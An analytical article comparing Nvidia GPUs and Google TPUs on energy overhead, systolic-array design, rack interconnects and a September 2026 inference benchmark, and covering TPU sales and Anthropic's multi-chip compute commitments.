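A programmable chip spends energy on working out what to do. It fetches an instruction, decodes it and collects the operands, the numbers to calculate with. In Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, this takes about 30 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, whatever the instruction. The energy for the arithmetic depends on how much of it the instruction does. A fixed-function chip, whose circuits carry out set operations without instructions, could at most save the 30 picojoules:

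largest saving = 30/(30 + arithmetic energy)

| Instruction | Arithmetic, picojoules | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four of each | 6 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% |

Dally's percentages are hard to compare because he divides by different quantities. His 2,000% overhead for the first instruction is relative to the arithmetic, but his 22% for the 16-bit matrix instruction is relative to the total. Relative to the arithmetic, the latter would be 27%, the figure he used in an earlier talk, according to slides from another Stanford course, CS348K (2024).

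Dally puts the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%. A fixed-function chip could do 1.12 times as much work with the same energy if the 11% is a share of total energy, or 1.11 times as much if it is relative to the energy used for arithmetic.

The strongest technical argument for the general-purpose chip is that the matrix instruction gave Nvidia most of what a rival could have gained by giving up programmability. A specialised design has an enormous advantage over a CPU. Dally cites a processor that spends 250 picojoules on an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers, when the addition itself needs 0.032. A GPU without matrix instructions would also be easy to beat, because a fixed-function chip would use only a twentieth of the energy. Dally credits more complex instructions with a 12.5-fold gain, which came largely from reducing overhead that a fixed-function chip would never have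 had.

### What the energy figures leave out

A fixed-function chip would save less than the full 30 picojoules, because that figure includes collecting the operands, which a chip without instructions also has to do.

But the figures also leave out the energy needed to bring data to the arithmetic units. By Dally's numbers, reading 32 bits takes 5 picojoules from a small memory nearby, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip and 640 from ordinary low-power memory outside it. The two matrices in the first Tensor Core instruction together hold 512 bits. Fetching them would take 800 picojoules from the large on-chip memory and more than 10,000 from outside the chip, while the arithmetic takes 110. The HBM in AI accelerators needs less energy than ordinary memory, but fetching data from it still takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

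Every accelerator therefore has to use each number it fetches many times. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, or n/2 multiplications per number fetched. That is 2 for 4×4 matrices and 128 for 256×256 matrices. A TPU reuses each number many times because it has very large matrix units in which each arithmetic unit passes numbers directly to its neighbour. Nvidia's larger tiles serve the same purpose. A specialised chip can still gain from a better layout, and Dally's 11% does not measure that gain.

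The one direct comparison involves Nvidia's Xavier, a chip for cars with a fixed-function neural-network unit that Dally once likened to Google's TPU. Stanford CS348K gives the unit's energy efficiency as about twice that of the V100's matrix instruction, whereas removing the instruction overhead alone would have made it only 1.27 times as efficient. Some of the remaining gain comes from switching off multipliers when an input is zero. Doubling efficiency is useful, but specialised chips have a far larger advantage over CPUs.

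Operations other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2% of the arithmetic in the BERT measurements described earlier. Even if a GPU did all of them with its least efficient instruction, they would add only about 3% to the energy for instructions and arithmetic, though they take up a much larger share of the running time.

The figures also measure energy, not cost. Patel told Huang that a TPU needs no space for the circuits that switch between threads. But the processor makes up less than 15% of a Blackwell GPU's manufacturing cost, so shrinking it by a quarter would save less than 4%. A designer would gain more by filling the space with more arithmetic units, which help in training and prefill but hardly at all in decode.

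Dally also points out that the designers of any chip, programmable or not, have to decide how much memory bandwidth to provide for each unit of arithmetic. A rival chip with a balance better suited to decode, or with the weights stored on the chip, could save far more than 11%. That saving would come from specialised memory, and the chip could still be programmable.

### Racks that work as one machine

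Since a large model doesn't fit on one GPU, its speed also depends on how fast GPUs can exchange data. For example, engineers can cut a matrix into four bands and give each of four GPUs one band to multiply. The GPUs then have to combine their results before the model can continue.

An H100 server links eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. The GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 Blackwell GPUs, each of which can send and receive 1.8 terabytes a second, twice as much as an H100. Nvidia packs the GPUs close together because electrical signals at this speed fade within a short distance. The switches between the GPUs can also do arithmetic. When many GPUs need to add up their results, each sends its numbers to a switch, which returns the sum. Dally says this halves the traffic.

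Mixture-of-experts models benefit in particular, because each token may need experts that sit on different GPUs. With eight-GPU servers, much of the resulting traffic has to cross a slower network between servers. In the rack, the experts can be spread across 72 GPUs that exchange tokens at full speed. Nvidia designs the whole rack, including the CPUs and switches, so customers get flexible chips but have fairly little freedom to change the system around them.

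### Huang's argument for programmability

In his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang defended the general platform with an argument that has three premises:

1. New algorithms improve AI far more than better transistors do. He puts the gain from transistors at about 25% a year and says leaps of 10 or 100 times need a change in the algorithm.
2. Researchers find new algorithms, and put them to use, sooner on a chip they can program freely.
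3. Developers write first for the platform with the most machines, and several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use.

If all of this is true, AI will keep advancing fastest on Nvidia's platform, even if another chip runs current algorithms more efficiently.

The evidence for the premise about algorithms is good. If anything, Huang is generous to transistors. His 25% a year would compound to a gain of nearly 15 times over 12 years, while Dally finds only three times in energy efficiency. On the other side, Dally recalls that VGG, an image-recognition network of the early 2010s, soon lost to GoogLeNet, which needed about a tenth of the operations. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese language model, to its mixture of experts and to a form of attention that needs less arithmetic. (Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones.)

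The link between programmability and new algorithms is weaker. Dally warns that a chip with one kind of attention built into its circuits could not have run DeepSeek's. Huang cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which combines a transformer with a state-space model, whose memory doesn't keep growing with the text. These are good reasons not to build a chip that runs only today's transformers, but they count much less against the TPU, which developers can also program, within limits. Dally himself says Google had been working on mixtures of experts for eight or ten years before DeepSeek V3.

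Researchers also tend to keep the algorithms that run well on the chips they have. When an audience member in Singapore raised this "hardware lottery" with Dally, he called it a very good thing. When asked how to break it, he replied, "Why would we want to?" The effect benefits Nvidia, but it also means that new algorithms succeed on GPUs partly because GPUs are common, and some methods that would suit other chips may never have been tested fairly.

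Nvidia's installed base is an advantage because it gives software more places to run and because millions of users have already found many of CUDA's bugs. Huang points out that when a program fails, its developer wants to be able to trust the layers underneath and look for the mistake in their own code. Nvidia's engineers also keep improving the software after a chip is released. Dally says that six months of software tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the MLPerf benchmark.

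### The 50-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell

Huang's main evidence is the step from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell. He says the transistors improved by about 75% but "Blackwell is 50 times Hopper". He first announced a 35-fold gain in energy efficiency, and he says Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis then put it at 50-fold in an article.

SemiAnalysis runs the inference benchmark InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX. It plots the tokens per second each GPU produces against the tokens per second each user receives. The result is a curve, because an operator can serve more users at once by responding to each more slowly. Huang gave the figure of 50 as a single number, without specifying the model or response speed it applied to.

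The published specifications show how much the chip itself can explain. Both peak speeds include skipped zeros:

| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits, petaFLOP/s | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Peak speed at lowest precision, petaFLOP/s | 4 (8-bit) | 20 (4-bit) | 5 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| NVLink bandwidth, terabytes a second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| GPUs in a standard server or rack | 8 | 72 | 9 |

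If calculation is the limit, the chip is 2.5 times as fast, partly because it uses two chips instead of one, and 4-bit numbers double that to five times. If memory is the limit, the chip is 2.4 times as fast, and 4-bit weights need half the bytes, which brings the gain to almost five times.

The remaining factor of ten must come from the rack, the software and the choice of response speed, but the published figures don't separate them. If software tuning contributed a factor of 2.5 to 3, as it did in the H100's first months, the rack and the response speed would account for a factor of three to four. This estimate is rough because Hopper's software was improving too.

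Blackwell's advantage over the H100 can depend heavily on response speed. Near the fastest response speed it can offer, an H100 server can handle only a few users at a time, so each GPU produces very few tokens. A Blackwell rack can still serve many users at that speed, and may produce 50 or more times as many tokens per GPU. For users who don't mind waiting, the ratio may be much closer to five. The higher figure would matter to a company selling fast coding assistants, but not to one that processes documents overnight.

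In 2024, Nvidia claimed gains for the B200 of 30 times in inference, 25 times in energy efficiency and only 4 times in training. The training figure is close to what the chip and the number format can explain, and it is the relevant one for judging which chips will train frontier models.

How fast a rival chip must be depends heavily on which of the two figures is used. Huang puts the two generations three years apart, so a fourfold gain is 59% a year and a 50-fold gain is about 270% a year. Under Thompson and Spanuth's break-even rule, with a million chips at the costs used earlier, a custom chip would have to start out 1.8 times as fast as the GPU at the lower rate and 6.6 times as fast at the higher rate.

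The comparison shows that the design of the whole system matters more than transistors, but it can't show that programmability caused the gain, because Hopper is just as programmable as Blackwell. Owners of specialised chips can also build larger racks, use lower-precision numbers and rewrite their software. The figures would support Huang's conclusion only if they showed GPUs improving faster than TPUs over the same years.

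### Do the largest customers need CUDA?

Dwarkesh Patel accepted that CUDA matters to a professor running experiments but doubted that it matters to the customers who supply most of Nvidia's revenue. He said the five largest cloud companies account for 60% of that revenue. They and the AI labs have the resources to write their own kernels, and they have to do so to get the last few per cent of performance. OpenAI created Triton, a kernel language that can also target other companies' chips. Patel added that AI should soon be good at writing kernels, because a computer can easily check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Nvidia would then have to compete on price and specifications, and he asked whether it could keep its margins.

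The first of Huang's two replies was that even expert customers need Nvidia's help. He said its engineers often make an AI lab's software twice as fast. If he is right, the labs are less self-sufficient than Patel suggested, and they would lose a good deal of performance at first if they moved to an unfamiliar chip. But other chipmakers can send engineers too. Huang also said that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels, which somewhat supports Patel's point that the skill of writing them is becoming easier to obtain.

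Huang also replied that cloud companies buy most of their Nvidia GPUs to rent to customers, including tens of thousands of AI companies. A cloud company that fills its data centres with its own chip has to persuade those customers to rewrite their software, whereas it can rent an Nvidia GPU to almost anyone. This is a good explanation of why Amazon and Google, which have their own chips, keep buying Nvidia's. Patel answered that much of the rented capacity goes to a few labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that can make other chips work. Huang said the premise was wrong but didn't give figures.

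Nvidia's latest results don't settle this. According to secwatch.observer, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses contributed $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, raising their share from about 31% to 44%. This looks like the broad market that Huang described, but the smaller clouds also rent to AI labs, and the published categories are based on who buys the chips, not who uses them.

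CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to small companies more than its sales to large labs. A start-up with ten engineers takes a real risk if it chooses another platform, while for a lab that spends billions on chips, rewriting its software costs little by comparison. Patel's objection is the stronger one in frontier AI, where a few labs do most of the training.

### Revenue, Rubin and the yearly schedule

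So far, Nvidia's sales show no sign of customers leaving. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, 110% more than a year earlier and 93% of the company's total. Its gross margin was 74.8%, slightly higher than a year earlier. For the next quarter, which is a week longer than usual, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

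Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is already shipping. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies had it in production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell. These results show that Nvidia can build and install the new systems quickly, but not how much faster or cheaper Rubin runs a model, which a buyer comparing it with a TPU needs to know.

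Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that no other chip team could promise a new product every year that a customer could safely bet a whole business on. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, five days before the results came out, but his departure is unlikely to affect the next few products. Dally estimates that designing a GPU takes 3,000 person-years, so Nvidia must already have made most of the decisions about the 2027 chip. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia can carry out its plans without Huang but has yet to show who will decide what comes after them.

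That decision includes how much further to specialise. When Patel asked why Nvidia didn't develop several very different chips at once, Huang said its engineers had simulated the alternatives and found them worse. But Nvidia has added chips from Groq for customers who will pay more for faster answers. In Dally's longer-term plan, a GPU would supply the memory, network and programmable cores, and part of the chip would be configurable. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, would assign some parts of the program to the ordinary cores and turn others into custom circuits. Dally thinks this would spare designers the hard part of making a specialised chip, which in his experience is everything around the special calculation, but he says Nvidia is still a long way from achieving it.

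## Google's TPU: from internal chip to product

Google started with a chip that could do little except multiply matrices and later added parts for other work, whereas Nvidia started with a flexible chip and added parts for neural networks. In a September 2026 benchmark, Google's Ironwood TPU was mostly slower than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs when both ran one large model at 8-bit precision, and its main advantage was that it cost less.

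### Why Google started in 2013

Google's engineers had discussed putting specialised chips in their data centres since 2006, but had decided against it because the few programs that could use them could run practically for free on servers with spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts that this changed in 2013. By one projection, if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks, which would have been very expensive with ordinary CPUs.

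Google therefore started an urgent project to make an inference chip with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money, and bought GPUs for training. Its engineers designed the chip, built it and had it running in data centres within 15 months. To save time, they left out circuits for skipping zeros and many energy-saving features. Without those energy-saving features, the chip drew 88% of its full power even at a tenth of its full load. It sat on a card in an existing server, whose CPU sent it every instruction, and it used only about a dozen kinds of instruction.

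### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The main part of the first TPU was a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 small arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock cycle. It is called systolic because this regular movement resembles a heartbeat.

A two-by-two grid of units shows how it works. Suppose each unit holds one weight throughout, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the inputs are (5, 6) and then (7, 8). The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. At each step, a unit multiplies the number arriving from the left by its weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input on to the right.

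| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The finished sums come out at the bottom as (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second. The array reads each input number from memory once, uses it twice, and never has to store an unfinished sum. Google's array uses each input number in 256 multiplications.

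Half of the cells in the table are empty because the array has to fill and drain. With B inputs and an n × n array, the units are busy for B/(B + 2n − 2) of the time. For 200 inputs and Google's array, that would be 28%. Google avoids most of this loss by loading the next weights in advance and sending each block of inputs in directly behind the previous one.

The array also needs very little control hardware, because each unit always performs the same operation on whatever data arrives. Given 200 inputs, one 12-byte instruction starts 13 million multiplications, compared with 64 for the instruction in Nvidia's first Tensor Core. The first TPU also had no caches, which keep copies of data that a program may need again, and no circuits for guessing the next instruction. Control took up 2% of the chip's area, arithmetic 30% and memory for data 37%.

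The disadvantage is that the array's fixed size doesn't suit every matrix. One of Google's networks used 600-by-600 matrices. The array had to process each one in nine blocks of 256 by 256, so on average only 61% of its units held a useful weight. A 512-by-512 array would have needed only four blocks, but each would have taken four times as long, raising the total from 18 microseconds to 32. When Jouppi and colleagues simulated the larger array, it didn't speed up any of their six test networks.

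Ironwood still has this problem because its arrays are also 256 by 256. Llama 3 8B can use at most half of such an array during attention because its attention heads are 128 numbers wide, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's gpt-oss, with heads of 64, can use at most a quarter. A GPU works in smaller tiles and loses almost nothing on either model.

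### What the first TPU achieved

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google used in the same data centres in 2015. Their six test networks represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the two GPUs on a K80 card. It did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU, or 14 to 16 times including the host server's power.

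These averages hide large differences. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one network and no faster on another.

Much of the TPU's speed advantage over Nvidia's K80 GPU came from a limit on response time. The developers of Google's most heavily used type of network wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. A TPU takes nearly the same time for every batch, so it could process 200 requests together and still meet the limit. It produced 225,000 answers a second, 80% of its maximum. The K80 could batch only 16 requests and produced 13,461 answers a second, 37% of its maximum. The TPU was 17 times as fast under the limit, but without it would have been less than eight times as fast.

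The number format also helped. The TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, while the K80 worked with floating-point numbers, which take more energy and chip space. The K80 also had no matrix instructions, whereas Nvidia's later GPUs can multiply 8-bit matrices. The results show how far a specialised chip could outperform a GPU that had no parts for neural networks, but people choosing a chip today don't have to make that comparison.

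Slow memory limited the first TPU. It supplied 34 gigabytes a second, about a fifth of what each K80 GPU had. To keep the array busy, the chip had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times, but four of the six networks tested used it only 64 to 200 times. On average, the array ran at 23% of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast, a far greater gain than a larger array would have brought.

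### Why Google added parts for irregular work

A systolic array is inefficient at looking up rows in a table. Recommendation systems, for example, store a list of numbers for each product as a row in a large table, and need only a few rows at a time, which depend on the user. A systolic array can retrieve a row only by multiplying the table by a list with a 1 in that row's position and zeros everywhere else. For a table of 100,000 rows, 99,999 of every 100,000 multiplications would be by zero.

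Google added units called SparseCores for this kind of work. They collect data from scattered addresses and leave the multiplying to the matrix units. Each Ironwood chip has four SparseCores and two TensorCores, Google's name for the parts that contain the matrix units. (Nvidia's Tensor Cores are something else.)

SparseCores also proved useful for language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the tokens meant for one expert are scattered among the others. The SparseCores gather them into a contiguous block, which the matrix units can process efficiently. Ibarra and colleagues report that improving this step raised the number of tokens served by 12%. The SparseCores can also add up results from different chips while the matrix units do other work, which brought a further 4% to 14%.

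However, handing work from one part of the chip to another takes time. For small batches, Google's engineers went back to sorting tokens with matrices of ones and zeros. This adds a huge number of unnecessary multiplications, but the array does them so quickly that the method was still 5% to 7% faster.

TPUs also have a vector unit for operations other than matrix multiplication. They use it to run hybrid models, which Huang cited as a reason to keep chips programmable. In Qwen3.5, the open Chinese model in the September benchmark, some layers use attention, while others keep a fixed-size summary of each request and update it with every token. Google's engineers split the update between the vector and matrix units, so that one prepares the next summary while the other calculates the output. Huang's argument therefore holds for chips with a single model architecture built in, but a TPU can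 run a hybrid once someone has written the kernels.

### Ironwood and the eighth generation

Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, consists of two processors side by side and has about six times as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor, Trillium. It is the first TPU with circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, but it has none for 4-bit ones.

Nvidia's racks connect every GPU to every other through switches, but each Ironwood chip connects directly to only six neighbours: those in front, behind, left, right, above and below. Messages to more distant chips pass through the ones in between. The chips at opposite ends of each row are also connected, so every row forms a ring. In a row of 16 chips, this cuts the longest trip from 15 hops to eight.

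A rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each edge. Google connects up to 144 such cubes, 9,216 chips in all, through optical switches. *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how these switches use tiny mirrors to steer beams of light from one rack to another. This saves power because the switch doesn't convert the light to electricity and back. If a link or chip fails, Google can turn the mirrors to route around it within seconds.

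This makes a much larger machine than Nvidia's rack, but each chip has a slower connection. Ironwood's links carry about 1.2 terabytes a second per chip, against 1.8 for a Blackwell GPU. The arrangement suits training, because engineers know in advance which chips will exchange data and can place neighbouring parts of a model on neighbouring chips. It suits mixture-of-experts inference less well, because a token may be routed to an expert on the far side of the machine.

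Google split the eighth generation into two chips. TPU 8t, for training, keeps the rings, while TPU 8i, for inference, replaces them with a flatter network called Boardfly. In a block of 8 by 8 by 16 chips connected in rings, the farthest chips are 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops apart. Boardfly reduces this to about seven for a machine of similar size. The 8i also has links twice as fast as Ironwood's and circuits for 4-bit numbers.

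It has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as before, which Google intends for the KV cache. The cache for a single 4,000-token request to Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 gigabytes, more than one chip can hold. A thousand chips could hold about 300 such caches, or nine if each request ran to 128,000 tokens. Many newer models keep smaller caches, but for long texts most of the cache will presumably stay in HBM.

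Separate chips for training and inference require a second design, and owners lose the freedom to switch a chip from one job to the other as demand changes. At volumes of a million or more, the second design adds little to the cost of each chip. The lost freedom may matter more, especially to a customer with fewer chips than Google.

### The InferenceX test of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first outside test of Ironwood on its InferenceX benchmark. The test compared Ironwood with two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, at 8-bit precision. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

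| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens a second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

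At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood was 19% cheaper per token than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. The token counts include the prompt, so only about 110,000 of every million tokens are answers.

Ironwood's advantage was largest when each user received tokens slowly. At 20 tokens a second per user, it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but its users waited longest for an answer to begin. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was slightly cheaper than Ironwood. The B200 was the stronger competitor in this test because the B300 cost more and was hardly any faster at 8 bits.

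The TPU's advantage was its lower price. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour over its life. Their other figures imply hourly costs of about $1.21 for an outside buyer of Ironwood, $1.73 for an Nvidia B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, an Ironwood chip produced about 14% fewer tokens than a B200 but cost an outside buyer 30% less, so each token cost less.

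In 2015 Google's first TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU it was compared with. In 2026 Google's chip ranged from 5% faster to about 30% slower, depending on the GPU and the response time. The two tests used very different networks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is far too large for that to explain. It fits Dally's argument that Nvidia's matrix instructions captured most of what a rival could gain by specialising. The remaining difference is largely in price, and Nvidia's margin accounts for much of it.

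### How far the result can be trusted

The hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's model, and the result depends heavily on them. Ironwood's advantage over the B200 at 100 tokens a second would disappear if an Ironwood chip cost an outside buyer $1.48 an hour instead of $1.21, or if the B200 became 18% cheaper to own. Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75%, so it could afford the necessary price cut.

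Google's engineers also spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this model, because small details of data layout can waste much of a TPU's capacity. The chip's vector unit handles 128 numbers at a time, and for models with a single set of keys and values on each device, half the space in the KV cache was empty padding. The engineers rearranged the cache so that twice as much text fitted into the same memory. With 128 requests at once, the chip then served 16.5% more tokens, and the median wait for the first token fell by 95%. A customer who brings a different model can't count on the same attention. At the time of the test, outsiders couldn't download the software, a version of the PyTorch framework for TPUs that Google was still testing privately.

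Google chose to support Qwen3.5 first. Ibarra and colleagues expect any chipmaker to begin with models that suit its hardware, because engineers who can write good kernels are scarce. A model with narrow attention heads, such as gpt-oss, might have given a very different result.

The 8-bit format also favours the TPU, because Blackwell can double its peak speed by using 4-bit numbers and Ironwood can't. Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia still leads when its GPUs use 4-bit numbers. They consider that comparison unfair because the answers get somewhat worse, but buyers can decide whether to accept that loss. If 4-bit numbers let a B200 serve 23% more tokens at the same cost, it would match Ironwood's cost per token at 100 tokens a second.

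Nvidia's best system, the GB300 rack, did better than the company's single chips. Its operators can run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. Google has done this with its own models for years, but it hadn't finished the software that would let outsiders do it on TPUs, so Ironwood had to run both stages on the same chips. At moderate response times, the GB300 delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues seem to have used Google's internal cost for this comparison. At an outside buyer's cost, the GB300's lead would be about 50%. The researchers forecast that the gap will close within months once the software is ready, which is plausible.

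A TPU appeared on this benchmark within five months of Huang's complaint in April that none had. His broader claim that no platform beats Nvidia's on performance for total cost held up better, because customers who bought Nvidia's best rack or accepted 4-bit numbers could still get more from Nvidia over part of the range. But the claim does not hold for every Nvidia GPU at every speed. The results cover one model on unreleased software, so they are weak evidence about AI in general, though they are much more than Google had offered the public in April.

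### Selling TPUs to competitors

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. With Ironwood, Google began to sell them too. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists three ways Google now makes money from TPUs: renting them out, selling whole systems for customers' own data centres, and supplying a cloud company it is setting up with the investment firm Blackstone. Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026) reported in May that Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who had worked at Google since 2003, would run that company.

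Several TPU customers compete with Google. Anthropic has made the best-known commitment, for a million chips. Meta agreed in February to rent TPUs for several billion dollars, according to a report in The Information that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised. The report's anonymous sources said Meta would train and run its next models on the chips.

The evidence for Oracle's plans is stronger because the company announced them itself. On 27 October, Oracle and Google said that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs (Oracle, 2026). Deutscher reports that installation will begin in 2027 and that Google has not previously supplied TPUs to another of the largest cloud companies. The TPUs will connect to each other through Google's own links and to the rest of the data centre through Oracle's network. The companies did not disclose the capacity, the price or which TPUs Oracle will get, according to EconoTimes'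 *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

OpenAI's plan to buy Google's chips is less certain. In *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips*, The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter and could not learn the financial terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also relied on a single anonymous source, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment. A few days later, LeMagIT reported in *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) that OpenAI had half-confirmed the plan, but the publication doubted that it would be worthwhile.

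SemiAnalysis earlier reported that OpenAI had won better terms from Nvidia by threatening to buy TPUs. If OpenAI does buy them, the purchase would not prove that TPUs are cheaper. Bloomberg describes the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly, and a company short of chips may buy whatever it can get.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed little about its TPU sales. On its results call for the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion in a year and that Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. Kurian gave no figure for TPU sales but said that Google's main cloud platform contributed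 most to the growth. If Alphabet counts TPU systems separately from that platform, they accounted for less than half of the increase, or under $8 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's data-centre revenue for its latest quarter was $107.6 billion.

Analysts expect much more. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley estimated in August that Google could sell $84 billion worth of TPUs outright in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc. That would average $21 billion a quarter, about a fifth of Nvidia's current data-centre revenue. Nowak assumed a gross margin of 30% for one of his sales estimates. A chip that costs Google $6,000 would sell for about $8,600 at that margin, compared with $24,000 at Nvidia's 75%. Google's costs already include Broadcom's profit, so a buyer would pay two margins, but the combined margin could still be well below Nvidia's. Huang's figure of 65% for suppliers of custom chips looks too high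 for Google if Nowak is even roughly right.

Revenue from outside customers could start the cycle that sustained Intel and now sustains Nvidia, in which sales of one chip fund the next. Google also still offers Nvidia's GPUs. According to Mujtaba in *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer*, its cloud has Rubin alongside the new TPUs, so customers whose software depends on CUDA can still rent from Google.

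Outside customers are also likely to push Google to make the TPU more general-purpose. Google's own researchers can choose matrix sizes that suit the array, but customers bring models that other people designed on GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions fit the array takes weeks of work to get running well. One that doesn't fit needs new kernels before it can match a GPU's performance. With more than 100 customers, Google will have to write many more of those kernels or build arrays that handle a wider range of matrix sizes efficiently.

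## Anthropic: one model family on three kinds of chip

Anthropic has disclosed far larger commitments to TPUs than any other outside customer. It also runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips and on GPUs, so it has already done the software work that is supposed to deter customers from leaving CUDA. It described the result to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public.

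### Which chips run Claude

When Anthropic (2026) announced a large TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom in April, it said it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs so it can assign each job to the chip that suits it best. It also said the variety makes its service more resilient.

The filing of 26 October adds AMD's GPUs to the list, which now covers four product families but still three kinds of chip. In July Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

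Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it manages all three kinds of chip as "a single, fungible pool" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Its own software decides which jobs go to which chips. The company says this software took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

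"Fungible" is probably too strong. Sending a customer's question to a TPU instead of a GPU is easy once both have a working copy of the model, but moving a half-finished training run is much harder. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest on research and development.

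Anthropic says it trains on all three kinds of chip, so Dwarkesh Patel's remark that Claude was trained on TPUs is incomplete. The company has not published how much of its work each chip does or which chips trained which model.

### How much Anthropic has committed to TPUs

Early coverage of the filing gave three figures for TPUs: $161.2 billion in leases through Broadcom, $114.5 billion with Google Cloud and a possible $125–150 billion more. They are not equally firm, and one is out of date.

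Rijo describes the $161.2 billion as leases of equipment from Broadcom. The equipment is almost certainly TPU systems. Broadcom has told US regulators that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* explains that a further gigawatt was due in 2026 under an earlier agreement with Google.

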